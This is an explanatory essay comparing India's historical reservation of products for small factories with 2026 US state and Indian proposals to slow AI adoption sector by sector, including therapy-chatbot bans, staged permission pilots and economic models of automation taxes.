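# Can governments slow AI sector by sector? The evidence of India's small-industry reservation policy

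## India's small-industry reservation policy and how it worked

Governments sometimes try to slow a technology only in certain industries, usually to protect jobs there. Several are now writing or proposing limits on the use of artificial intelligence in particular occupations. India's experience offers evidence on whether governments can slow a technology this way and what the drawbacks are. From 1967 to 2015, under a policy officials called reservation, the Indian government kept a list of manufactured products that, with limited exceptions, only small factories could start making or make more of.

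India's governments kept the reservation policy for almost half a century, mainly to create jobs. They then took products off the reserved list in batches over many years, a process known as dereservation, which allows economists to compare factories that lost their protection early with those that lost it late. The parallel with AI is limited because reservation restricted the size of firms but let owners choose their machines.

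In practice the two could overlap. The Expert Committee on Small Enterprises (1997), a panel under Abid Hussain that reviewed the government's small-industry policy, gives the example of washing soap. Basic soap needs little equipment, but soap with a smooth lather and a fragrance needs a mechanised process, and the machinery for it cost more than a small factory could legally own. The size limit therefore left mechanised soap to the large factories that already made it, whose capacity was frozen.

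A sector brake is a rule that delays, limits or forbids a technology in one industry or occupation while leaving it free elsewhere. Reservation acted as one through limits on firm size, while a separate Indian law restricts the technique itself by keeping certain cloth for handloom weavers. A sector brake can fail through evasion, which means secretly breaking the rule, as when a large factory makes more of a reserved product than its licence allows. It can also fail through leakage, which means activity moving lawfully to where the rule does not reach, as when customers buy the same product from abroad. The Expert Committee reported both in India. A government can answer evasion with inspectors and fines, but it must widen the rule to stop leakage.

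### Why small factories

Reservation was meant partly to create jobs for India's surplus labour. India had far more people in need of work than its factories employed, and little capital to build more. If small workshops employ more people per rupee of equipment than large mills do, shifting production to workshops lets the same capital employ more people. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) gives this as a main reason for India's support of small industry.

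Sen and Ray (2015), in *The Ascent and Decline of Reservation in Indian Small Scale Industries*, trace the idea to Gandhi and the planner P. C. Mahalanobis, whose views otherwise had little in common. Gandhi wanted village industries, centred on hand-spun cloth, to fill villagers' spare time. Mahalanobis wanted heavy industry. His 1955 model divided investment among four sectors, each with its own capital cost per job. Because heavy industry needs a lot of capital per worker, the plan relied on small-scale production of consumer goods to provide the jobs.

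Officials also thought that small factories could not compete in an open market with large firms, which had economies of scale, wider marketing networks, easier credit and money for advertising. The government meant reservation to offset these advantages.

### How the list grew

The government began the policy in April 1967 by reserving 47 items for small industry. It had no specific legal power to do so until Parliament supplied one in 1984, and the economist Rakesh Mohan, quoted by Sen and Ray, finds it remarkable that nobody challenged the policy in court before then. This is probably partly because the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act (India Code, 1951) already required larger firms to get a licence to open a factory, make a new article or expand substantially. Officials could enforce the reservations by refusing the licence.

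Under the 1984 amendment, an advisory committee had to consider whether small units could make an article economically, how many jobs this would create, whether it would spread entrepreneurship, and whether it would keep economic power from concentrating. The government then issued an order naming the article and a date of reservation. It laid the order before both houses of Parliament, which had thirty days in session to amend or annul it. Critics still called the choice of products arbitrary.

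The list of reserved products grew from 180 items in June 1976 to 504 in April 1978, according to the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2006-2007*. The industrial policy of 1977 had declared that anything small industry could make should be made only by small industry. On the same day in April 1978 the count rose again, to 807, largely because officials had rewritten the list using the codes of the national industrial classification. Tyabji (1984) noted in *Nature of Small Enterprise Development* that most of the entries were old ones described more carefully. On the new count, the list peaked at 873 items in October 1984.

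A similar difference in counting explains why sources disagree about the 1990s. Martin and colleagues write of more than 1,000 products by 1996, while the Expert Committee on Small Enterprises, reporting in January 1997, writes of around 830. Both are right, because the list had 836 numbered items and one item could cover several products. At the level of nine-digit codes, the finest in the classification, the Committee's appendix gives 1,045 products under those 836 items. Joining the older counts of items to the newer counts of products creates a false surge in the early 1990s, when the list in fact did not change between July 1989 and December 1996. Small factories made about 8,000 products in 1996, so the list protected roughly 13 percent of them.

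### Who counted as small

To make a reserved product freely, a factory had to qualify as small-scale industry. In 1955 an official board had defined this as having fewer than 50 workers (100 if the factory used no power) and no more than 500,000 rupees of capital. The ministry dropped the worker limit in 1960. In 1966 the government narrowed the capital limit to cover only plant and machinery, and this limit is the investment ceiling. Officials valued each machine, new or second-hand, at the price its owner had paid, with no deduction for wear. The table follows Tyabji up to 1980 and Sen and Ray after that.

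| Year of change | Ceiling for an ordinary small factory (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.5 (all fixed assets) |
| 1966 | 0.75 (plant and machinery only, from here on) |
| 1975 | 1 |
| 1980 | 2 |
| 1985 | 3.5 |
| 1990 | 6 |
| 1997 | 30 |
| 1999 | 10 |
| 2006 | 50 |

The early increases in the ceiling mostly offset rising prices. Tyabji offers the official price index for non-electrical machinery as a very broad guide. It rose from 100 in 1970-71 to 175 in 1975-76 and 246 in 1980-81. By that measure, the 1975 ceiling allowed about a quarter less machinery than the 1970 ceiling, and the 1980 ceiling allowed about 8 percent more than the 1970 one.

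The ceiling counted machines at their original price, so a factory that replaced an old lathe with a more expensive new one moved closer to the limit even if the new lathe did the same work. An official committee recorded this complaint in 1972 but doubted that many firms had the problem. It thought that only about 1,500 of the 281,000 registered small units might be near the limit. So the ceiling constrained few existing factories, though presumably those best able to grow. The count does not show how many larger firms would have entered these markets if the rules had let them.

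The government raised the ceiling to 30 million rupees in 1997, following the Expert Committee's advice, and cut it to 10 million in December 1999. The lower ceiling matters most for the evidence because it applied during most of the years in which the government dismantled the list. The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2003-2004* records exceptions for 13 stationery items and 10 drug items, which had a ceiling of 50 million.

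Small-scale status also depended on ownership. Under the rules of the early 2000s, other companies could hold at most 24 percent of a small factory's shares (Anand 2020, *Small Scale Undertakings*). A factory that exceeded this limit lost its status, however little machinery it had.

### What larger firms could still do

When the government reserved a product, large factories already making it could continue, but they needed a Carry On Business licence. The licence capped a factory's capacity at its highest output in the previous three years. After 1984, large producers that had never obtained the registration or licence the Act required had three months to stop.

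The cap stopped the factory from expanding, but the ban on new large producers also protected it from new rivals of its own size. By the mid-1990s, officials reviewing the list saw near-monopolies in shoe polish and toothpaste, according to their *Review of the List of Items Reserved for Manufacture*, published by the Development Commissioner (MSME), the office in charge of small industry.

A medium or large firm could build new capacity for a reserved product if it undertook to export most of its output, since goods sold abroad take no customers from small factories at home. According to the Expert Committee, the required share was 75 percent, or 50 percent for ready-made garments. According to Anand, by the early 2000s a factory that gave up its small status to take in more outside capital also had to export 50 percent of its output.

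The policy covered only manufacturing, not repair work or other services, and a large company could still market and sell reserved goods that others made. By the 1990s, most of the system that reservation grew out of was gone. Martin and colleagues note that 93 percent of industries no longer needed production licences by 1998.

### One factory at the ceiling

A hypothetical factory in 2001 makes bolts and nuts, which stayed on the reserved list until 2007. Its owner has paid 9.5 million rupees for machinery over the years and now wants a press that costs 2 million.

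Without the press, the factory remains small. The owner can still hire workers and run extra shifts, since neither counts towards the ceiling, but the factory can grow only by using the same machines more.

Buying the press takes the total to 11.5 million rupees, so the factory is no longer small-scale. It may keep making bolts under a Carry On Business licence, but that licence sets bolt capacity by reference to the date when the owner had to apply for it, so the factory can't legally make more bolts with the press. The owner could use the press for a product not on the list, and perhaps stop making bolts. The owner could also apply for an industrial licence and promise to export most of the output, but that is little help to someone who sells to nearby builders.

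Martin and colleagues, following Mohan, say a factory in this position had to stop making the reserved product. The licence made the written rules a little less strict, but a sensible owner would still have stayed under the ceiling or expanded into other products. Tyabji mentions that an owner could also split the business into two units.

Officials knew that the ceiling discouraged small factories from growing. The committee behind the Development Commissioner (MSME) review proposed letting any small factory with five years of commercial production exceed the ceiling and keep making its reserved products if it exported at least 30 percent of the additional output.

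### How much of Indian industry it touched

Martin and colleagues matched the list of reserved products to the Annual Survey of Industries, the government's survey of registered factories. Of the 30,850 factories they could use from the 2000 survey, 8,040, or 26 percent, made at least one reserved product. Those factories employed about 1.5 million of the 5.2 million workers in the data.

Studies of small units alone disagree widely on the share that made reserved products. The census of registered small units for 1987-88 put it at 36 percent. A survey of 657 units in 1993 found only 8 percent, and the remaining respondents did not know that the list existed. Another survey, of 648 units in 1994-95, found 40 percent. The 26 percent figure is the most reliable, because Martin and colleagues used a large sample and matched products to the list carefully. But it covers registered factories of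 every size and leaves out the unorganised sector, the unregistered small workshops where most Indian manufacturing workers earn their living.

Large-scale dereservation began in April 1997, when the government removed 15 items from the reserved list. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry (2015) removed the last 20 on 10 April 2015.

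## Sector rules on AI in force or proposed in 2026

Ten years after India removed the last items from its reserved list, American states began passing laws to slow artificial intelligence in particular sectors. Unlike reservation, most of these laws limit how work is done, so a hospital chain and a therapist working alone must follow the same rule. Such laws are technique restrictions, like India's handloom law.

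Rules that slow AI in particular lines of work take four main forms. Governments can reserve certain tasks for licensed people, require a human to be present, or permit a use in stages with less supervision at each stage. They can also plan the order in which different uses may begin, as India's Economic Survey has proposed. Other new laws only require companies to disclose things such as the use of a chatbot or the cause of a layoff. Surveys of state AI laws often list these alongside the restrictions, but they don't limit how fast a company can automate.

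### Tasks kept for licensed people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban therefore applies to companies that sell therapy chatbots as well as clinics that want to use them.

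Licensed professionals may still use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing, and support work such as keeping therapy notes. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and agree to its use. A professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients, including by reassuring someone in distress. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

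The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that people confide in but nobody markets as therapy may therefore fall outside the Act.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The law's stated purpose is to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously (IDFPR 2025), and Kyle Hillman of the Illinois social workers' association praised it as a win for the public and for "professional integrity". Although the text does not mention jobs, Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) lists the law among attempts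 to stem job losses, and a ban on replacing therapists with software does protect therapists' work.

Other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026, though the bans differ a good deal in what they forbid. The table draws on *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), which is based on the official texts of the laws. For Colorado and Maine, it draws on two surveys, Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) and *6 states regulating AI in mental health*.

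| State | What the law restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering AI programmed to practise mental health care; clinicians' use of AI in direct care | In force since July 2025 |
| Illinois | Therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it; the tasks a professional may hand to AI | In force since August 2025 |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | In force since July 2026 |
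| Maine | Therapy through AI without a licensed professional | In force since July 2026 |
| Colorado | Psychotherapy by anyone but a licensed professional; marketing chatbots as equivalent to one | In force since August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same as Illinois | Enacted June 2026; sources differ on the start date |
| Vermont | Therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Passed June 2026 |

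Tennessee's law covers only advertising, so a company there can offer a mental health chatbot as long as it does not present it as a qualified professional. For Rhode Island, Moen gives a start date of 22 June 2026, while Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027.

Penalties also vary. Nevada's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can impose fines of up to $15,000 per violation, more than Illinois allows. Tennessee sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation under its consumer protection act, which also lets individuals sue. In Maine, offering AI therapy without a licensed professional counts as an unfair trade practice. The provisions in the table deal with patient care and honest marketing, so they appear to be safety rules.

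California's legislature passed SB 903, which would have forbidden offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote it, said he wanted AI to be free to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but signed a broader one, AB 1979 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

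AB 1979 covers every clinical function that state law reserves for licence holders. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), healthcare providers may not use AI to perform such a function independently or to advise unlicensed staff to perform one. The ban on advising unlicensed staff probably matters more for jobs. Without it, a clinic could replace a nurse with a cheaper assistant who follows the software's instructions, and truthfully say that a human did the work. The governor's office presents the law as a way to keep clinicians' judgement at the centre of care.

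A third California law, which Newsom signed on the same day in September 2026, extends the idea to lawyers, who may not hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement, entirely to AI. The stated aim, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), is to keep lawyers responsible for practising law.

#### Teachers and nurses

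Illinois's *Public Act 104-0201*, which the governor signed in August 2025, directs each community college board to require that a qualified individual teach every course. A course may not use AI in place of a teacher "as the sole source of instruction", but teachers may use AI to supplement their own instruction. The Act sets no penalty and leaves compliance to the boards.

State senator Mike Porfirio, a supporter, said the measure would protect teachers' jobs and secure a legitimate education for students, according to The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*. Paul Jacobs, a representative who opposed it, called it too vague to work. The job protection looks weak, because nothing in the text limits how many students or courses one teacher may cover with AI's help. A college could keep a teacher on every course and still employ fewer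 teachers.

California will have a similar rule for public schools from 2027. Under AB 2148, the employees and contractors who teach must be human, though schools can still use AI as a tutoring tool. Banchariya (2026) reports in *California passes law to ensure your child is taught* that the original bill would have banned AI and educational technology from public schools. Al Muratsuchi, who wrote the bill, pointed to AI's unknown effect on education.

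The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars a "nonhuman entity" only from using eight nursing titles, such as registered nurse or nurse practitioner. It does not reserve any tasks for nurses, and its text sets no penalty. Bloomberg Government cites it as a restriction on using AI to replace nurses, but a hospital may give a nurse's work to software if it calls the software something else.

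In its summary, the legislature gave patient confusion as the concern. Nurses had also become anxious about their jobs after a company announced an AI program costing $9 an hour for work that nurses did at ten times that rate, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). Washington State took up a similar bill on nursing titles, whose supporters cited both patient safety and worker protection.

### Required human presence

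A rule requiring a driver in every vehicle would protect jobs more firmly than one requiring a qualified teacher on every course, because each truck would still need its own driver however good the software became. Legislatures in California and Colorado passed bills requiring human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, but both governors vetoed them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also vetoed a bill that would have discouraged the automation of dockworkers' jobs in the state's ports. Bloomberg Government describes all three bills as attempts to prevent job losses.

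Unions have kept pressing for such rules. The California Federation of Labor Unions has also sought limits on self-checkout machines to protect cashiers, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, told Bloomberg Government that much of its work has centred on preventing displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to technology. The bills that most openly protected jobs did badly, while the therapy bills, whose stated aim was safety, passed easily.

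Unions can also win staffing rules by contract. The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. To protect jobs, its master contract with port employers bars fully automated equipment until 2030. The union enforces the ban through the contract's grievance process, so the ban needs no regulator or governor's signature, but it covers only the ports whose employers signed the contract.

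Most of the human-presence rules that have become law require a person to check a decision. California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result with other relevant information. The employer must then tell the worker that it used the system and, on request, describe the worker's data used in the decision. These duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 because of the burden of its notice requirements.

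SB 947 reserves one task, the final decision to dismiss a worker, for people. It applies to every industry, so it is not strictly a way to slow AI by sector. Its main aim is fair treatment of workers who might lose their jobs because of a faulty score, and it does not stop employers from automating those jobs.

Several states have a comparable rule for health insurance. Georgia, for example, forbids insurers to issue a denial by AI unless a licensed healthcare provider reviews and approves it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) compared the state laws and found that they share the principle that AI may speed up an insurer's work but cannot be the sole basis for denying care. These rules are meant to keep patients safe. They probably save few jobs, since one reviewer can check the output of many machines.

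### Staged permission

Utah has chosen to let AI into a licensed task step by step. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
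- From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, presumably an easier case because a doctor had originally chosen the medicine.

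The supervision is meant to protect patients. Unlike a ban, it loosens as the number of patients grows, so legislators don't have to vote to relax it. Indian officials had to make a new decision each time they removed a batch of products from the reserved list. A patient count is a crude test, though, because five hundred acne cases might reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one. The state would presumably enforce the rules by suspending or ending the pilot.

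A regulator can also withdraw a stage of permission it has already granted. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026), the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

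The state acted only for safety, though human taxi drivers may gain some freeway trips while the bar lasts. The penalty is more direct than a fine, because a company that needs permission to operate loses business as soon as the regulator withdraws it. Illinois can't do this to a chatbot company that never applied for permission. Its department must first find a violation, investigate it and hold a hearing.

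### Planned sequencing in India

The Indian proposal is the most ambitious of the four forms. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Indian finance ministry's annual Economic Survey for 2025-26, proposes an AI Economic Council to coordinate the spread of AI with the country's education and training systems. The Council would be separate from the AI Governance Group that the electronics ministry had proposed.

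One of the Council's most urgent tasks would be to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption". It might have the power to sort uses of AI into three classes, "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". The sorting would depend on whether the country's data, skills and legal frameworks were ready and whether its labour market could adjust. A technically sound use could therefore be delayed because too many of the workers it displaced would be unable to find other jobs.

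The Council would also require an assessment of the effect on jobs before a deployment, including plans for mitigation and transition. Every major deployment or policy proposal would have to show a credible path to net social and economic benefit, which could include employment, wider productivity gains or better public services. The Council would work with private firms on a ten-year roadmap of which jobs AI would affect, where displacement would concentrate, and how many jobs AI would automate or augment. The Survey also calls for transparency reports and product registration so that officials can track the rate of deployment.

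The stated aim is mainly to protect jobs, but also to ensure safety. The chapter argues that India has abundant labour and that rapid AI deployment could displace workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. It also concedes that delaying adoption to protect jobs could trap firms at low productivity, so it treats the problem as how fast to adopt AI. It proposes firm limits on risky uses such as predictive policing and facial recognition, whatever the effect on employment.

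The box describing the proposed Council does not assign any use to a class, and it sets no penalties, appeal procedure or date by which officials must review a deferred use. Elsewhere, the chapter favours incentives over mandates and recommends that binding rules come last, after coordination and capacity. Oversight would fall to each sector's existing regulators rather than come under one general AI law. It is therefore hard to say whether "defer" would mean a ban, a refusal of public money or only advice.

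The closest precedent for the Council is the advisory committee of 1984, which also had to forecast jobs. The committee's advice could lead to a binding order, whereas the Survey's proposals are only advisory. The Council's forecasts would also be harder to make, because it would have to predict the effects of a technology that changes every few months, while the committee dealt with products that factories already made by known methods.

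Nitin Gadkari, as India's road transport minister, said in 2017 that the country would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs, and he repeated this in 2023. The only stated aim of this sector brake is to protect jobs, but it rests on a minister's statements and has none of the tests or stages that the Survey proposes.

### Rules that only require notice or disclosure

California's SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds to the notice that employers must already give 60 days before a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The notice must now include information about AI if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses, but an employer that files it may still go ahead. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law does not change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, the notice period or the penalties.

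The aim is to collect information about jobs, because policymakers lack reliable data on when and where AI contributes to layoffs, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The state's labour federation sponsored both SB 951 and SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions pressed Newsom on nine AI bills and won seven. The two he vetoed would have protected health workers.

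New York's experience suggests that such notices may reveal little. The state began asking in 2025 whether AI or automation had caused a mass layoff, and by that October no employer had answered yes. In the first nine months of that year, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks corporate layoff announcements, counted about 17,000 job losses that employers attributed to AI or automation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Challenger's count is not limited to New York and includes layoffs too small to need a notice. Still, companies that fear a public backlash have a reason to give another cause, while those that want to impress shareholders may choose to cite AI.

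Rules on disclosure to customers work in a similar way. Unlike Illinois, Utah permits mental health chatbots, but it requires them to identify themselves as AI before use, after seven days without use and whenever a user asks. The state's consumer protection division can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation. The same law bars companies from selling users' health information and from using what they type to target advertisements. The law aims to protect consumers rather than jobs. It may make chatbots less profitable, but it still allows software to compete with therapists.

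### Federal efforts to override state laws

Almost all the American rules above are state laws, and Congress could override them. In 2025, a provision in President Trump's budget bill would have barred states from making AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Illinois enacted its therapy law a few weeks later, and Digital Health Insights presents the law as a use of the freedom that the vote preserved. The ban would probably have severely affected the Illinois law, because that law names AI specifically instead of applying equally to all unlicensed providers.

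The Trump administration first threatened to cut funding to states whose AI rules might stifle innovation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on court rulings and on how much each state needs the money.

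Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's slate of worker laws anyway, nine months after the order. The day before, Trump announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, and Newsom criticised him for the lack of comprehensive federal rules, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Moen, writing in late October 2026, found no federal statute on AI therapy. The state rules stand until Congress passes a law that displaces them or a court strikes them down.

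## The case for slowing automation in chosen sectors

Most American AI laws are justified on safety grounds, so their supporters don't need a theory of employment. But a government that slows a technology to protect jobs has to explain why firms would otherwise adopt it too fast. Indian officials had an explanation long before AI, and economists have since offered several more. Most of these explanations justify a modest, temporary tax on automation, and only one directly justifies keeping a technology out of particular sectors.

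### The 1997 case for small industry

The Expert Committee on Small Enterprises wanted India to abolish reservation, but before criticising the policy it made a case for helping small factories. It started from the prices of labour and capital. Large Indian firms paid higher wages than small ones but borrowed more cheaply. The wage difference favours small factories and the borrowing difference favours large ones, but the two don't necessarily cancel out.

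The Committee thought that the higher wages large firms pay did not offset their advantage in cheaper capital. A large firm that pays more can choose steadier workers and train them, so it recovers much of the extra wage in output. A small firm that pays more interest gets nothing extra for it, because capital does not vary in quality in this way. "A rupee is a rupee", the Committee wrote. Small factories therefore face higher costs than they should, and the economy has too few of them. Large firms find machines too cheap and buy too many for the number of people they employ.

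The Committee's evidence included a 1979 study of Mumbai, which found that workers in the largest factories earned twice as much as those in small establishments, even after allowing for differences such as skill. Wages rose steadily with size and levelled off only at 500 to 999 workers. If labour law had caused the gap, they should have jumped at the size where the Factories Act began to apply. The Committee concluded that large firms paid more mainly because their workers produced more, and that cheap capital was an important reason.

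Credit costs small firms more for reasons that are hard to remove. A bank spends almost as much assessing a small loan as a large one, and the owner of a small firm has little to pledge as security. The best remedy would be to fix lending, but governments had found that they could do only a limited amount there, so the Committee accepted direct support for small industry as the second-best policy.

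Fairness was another argument for slowing automation. Workers in small factories usually receive a larger share of the value they add. An economy of small firms also spreads profits among more owners and pays more of the total wage bill to low-paid groups. But the Committee said that more workshops with the same low earnings would not make incomes more equal. Small firms had to become more productive, and holding back big factories in industries with large economies of scale would make the country poorer.

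This is a case for credit, training and technical help. The Committee conceded only that reservation had been useful in its early years, when it encouraged new small firms to start. Part of the argument also applies to AI. If taxes or cheap finance make a machine cost a firm less than it costs society, the firm will automate some work that people should still be doing. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) cites research showing that American taxes favour automation in this way. The natural remedy, though, is to correct the price for every sector that buys the machine, since the wrong price affects them all.

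### Displacement faster than the economy can absorb

India's Economic Survey argues for pacing AI because of how fast it could displace workers. It expects the losses to concentrate in low-value service tasks, where firms have the strongest reason to cut costs. It also warns that India's IT industry could suffer, because foreign clients may no longer need to send routine work to India. Slowing automation in Indian sectors couldn't prevent that loss, since the clients would automate the work in their own offices.

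The Survey offers little evidence of job losses as of the end of 2025, and it cites American and Danish studies that found little disruption. It also reports its own test on American professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, employment in these industries rose less for a given rise in output than it had before, while the rest of the private sector showed almost no such change. The Survey does not claim that AI caused the shift, so its case for pacing rests mostly on what may happen later.

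Some supporters of slowing automation accept that delay could keep productivity low, but argue that a late adopter can learn from others' mistakes. In their view, the countries that moved first are now stuck with energy-intensive systems and large financial commitments that may not pay off.

#### An illustrative example: 100,000 workers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the pace of automation can matter. Suppose a sector employs 100,000 people, and 8 percent of the workforce leaves each year to retire or take other jobs. Software will replace half of the jobs. Employers cut the same number of jobs each year, and they lay people off only when too few leave by choice.

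If the change takes two years, employers cut 25,000 jobs a year. In the first year 8,000 people leave, so employers lay off 17,000. In the second year 6,000 of the remaining 75,000 leave, and employers lay off another 19,000.

If the change takes ten years, employers cut only 5,000 jobs a year. In each of the first eight years, more than 5,000 people leave, so employers are still hiring. In the last two years, the number who leave falls short of the cuts by 200 and then 600.

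| During the cuts | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who leave by choice | 14,000 | 62,000 |
| New workers hired | 0 | 12,800 |
| Workers laid off | 36,000 | 800 |
| Jobs remaining at the end | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The slower schedule avoids 35,200 layoffs, although the same number of jobs disappears under both schedules. But over the decade, people do 200,000 more years of work that software could have done, or nearly six years for each layoff avoided. The slower schedule also leaves fewer openings for newcomers. Under the two-year schedule, employers start replacing leavers again in year three and hire 32,000 people by the end of year ten, compared with 12,800 under the slower one. Some of those 32,000 might be people the same employers had laid off.

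The result depends heavily on how many people leave by choice, and fewer are likely to leave when other jobs are scarce. If only 4 percent leave each year, the two-year schedule causes 43,000 layoffs and the ten-year schedule 19,000.

#### When retraining has a queue

In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models what happens to people after they lose their jobs. The key assumption is that retraining capacity is limited, because governments and firms can't quickly add instructors, places and counsellors. Displaced workers queue for retraining, and the longer the queue gets, the more of them give up and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early.

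He compares two paths that end with the same amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast one. He sets the model so that 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slow path, to match data on displaced workers. On the fast path, 26 percent do. At the peak, the slow path displaces about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and the model's formula implies nearly 9 percent for the fast one.

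In the model, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Displacing one five years after the peak costs them 0.46 years. The firm that automates doesn't pay this cost, so it can profit from moving early even when society would gain from a delay.

The fast path can still be better if AI raises productivity enough. Levy Yeyati calculates that it breaks even if full adoption raises labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent in total, or by 12 percent if free time is given no value. With ample retraining capacity, the 7.2 percent threshold falls to 3.4 percent. On these numbers, the fast path would be better if AI raised productivity by, say, a fifth, even though it drives people out of work.

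The model has a single queue for the whole economy, so it supports slowing automation overall rather than in any one sector. But it also suggests a reason to stagger automation across sectors, because clerks and drivers who lose their jobs in different years don't compete for the same retraining places. This is probably the best economic argument for the Survey's proposal to let some uses of AI go ahead while deferring others.

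### Workers who cannot borrow or move

Beraja and Zorzi find another reason why firms automate too fast: displaced workers can rarely borrow enough to get through the transition. A displaced worker's income falls, then partly recovers as the worker moves to a new occupation, but lenders rarely let workers borrow against those later earnings. A firm deciding how much to automate weighs present against future income at the market interest rate. A worker who has run out of savings puts far more weight on present income than the market rate implies. The firm therefore gives the early loss of wages less weight than displaced workers do.

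The efficiency argument for slowing automation holds only if the government can't pay displaced workers enough to get them through the transition. Beraja and Zorzi find that when it can't, a tax on investment in automation is worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality.

When the model is fitted to American wages since 1980, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, peaks at around 7 percent after a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80 percent rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent.

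That is a small gain. In a 2022 draft of the same paper, Beraja and Zorzi had estimated it at 4 percent, twenty times as much. But they report that the gain is larger when wages in automated jobs diverge from other wages faster than they did in the American data. AI might cause such a divergence, because it could spread faster than the automation of routine jobs did.

The argument in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) depends on how slowly people change occupations. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers in routine American jobs moved out of them each year. At that rate, half would still be there after about 25 years. In their model, workers can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Suppose a machine costs $20 for each hour of work it replaces. With a 10 percent tax on the machine, employers will pay a person up to $22 an hour, so the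 tax raises pay for everyone still in the occupation.

A tax on automation should fall as workers leave the affected occupation, because fewer of them benefit from it. It should fall faster if higher pay persuades workers to stay in an occupation with no future. For the automation of routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo calculate a best tax of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in their quickest phase-out. Automation left the affected workers 1 to 3 percent worse off, but with the tax they would have lost nothing and might have gained up to 1 percent.

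Lehr and Restrepo's tax is more targeted than Beraja and Zorzi's, because it falls on machines that replace particular groups of workers. But their results don't extend to a ban. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technical progress itself, even without a tax. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, and the government keeps the revenue. Slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. A ban also raises no revenue, and it stops the most valuable uses along with the barely worthwhile ones.

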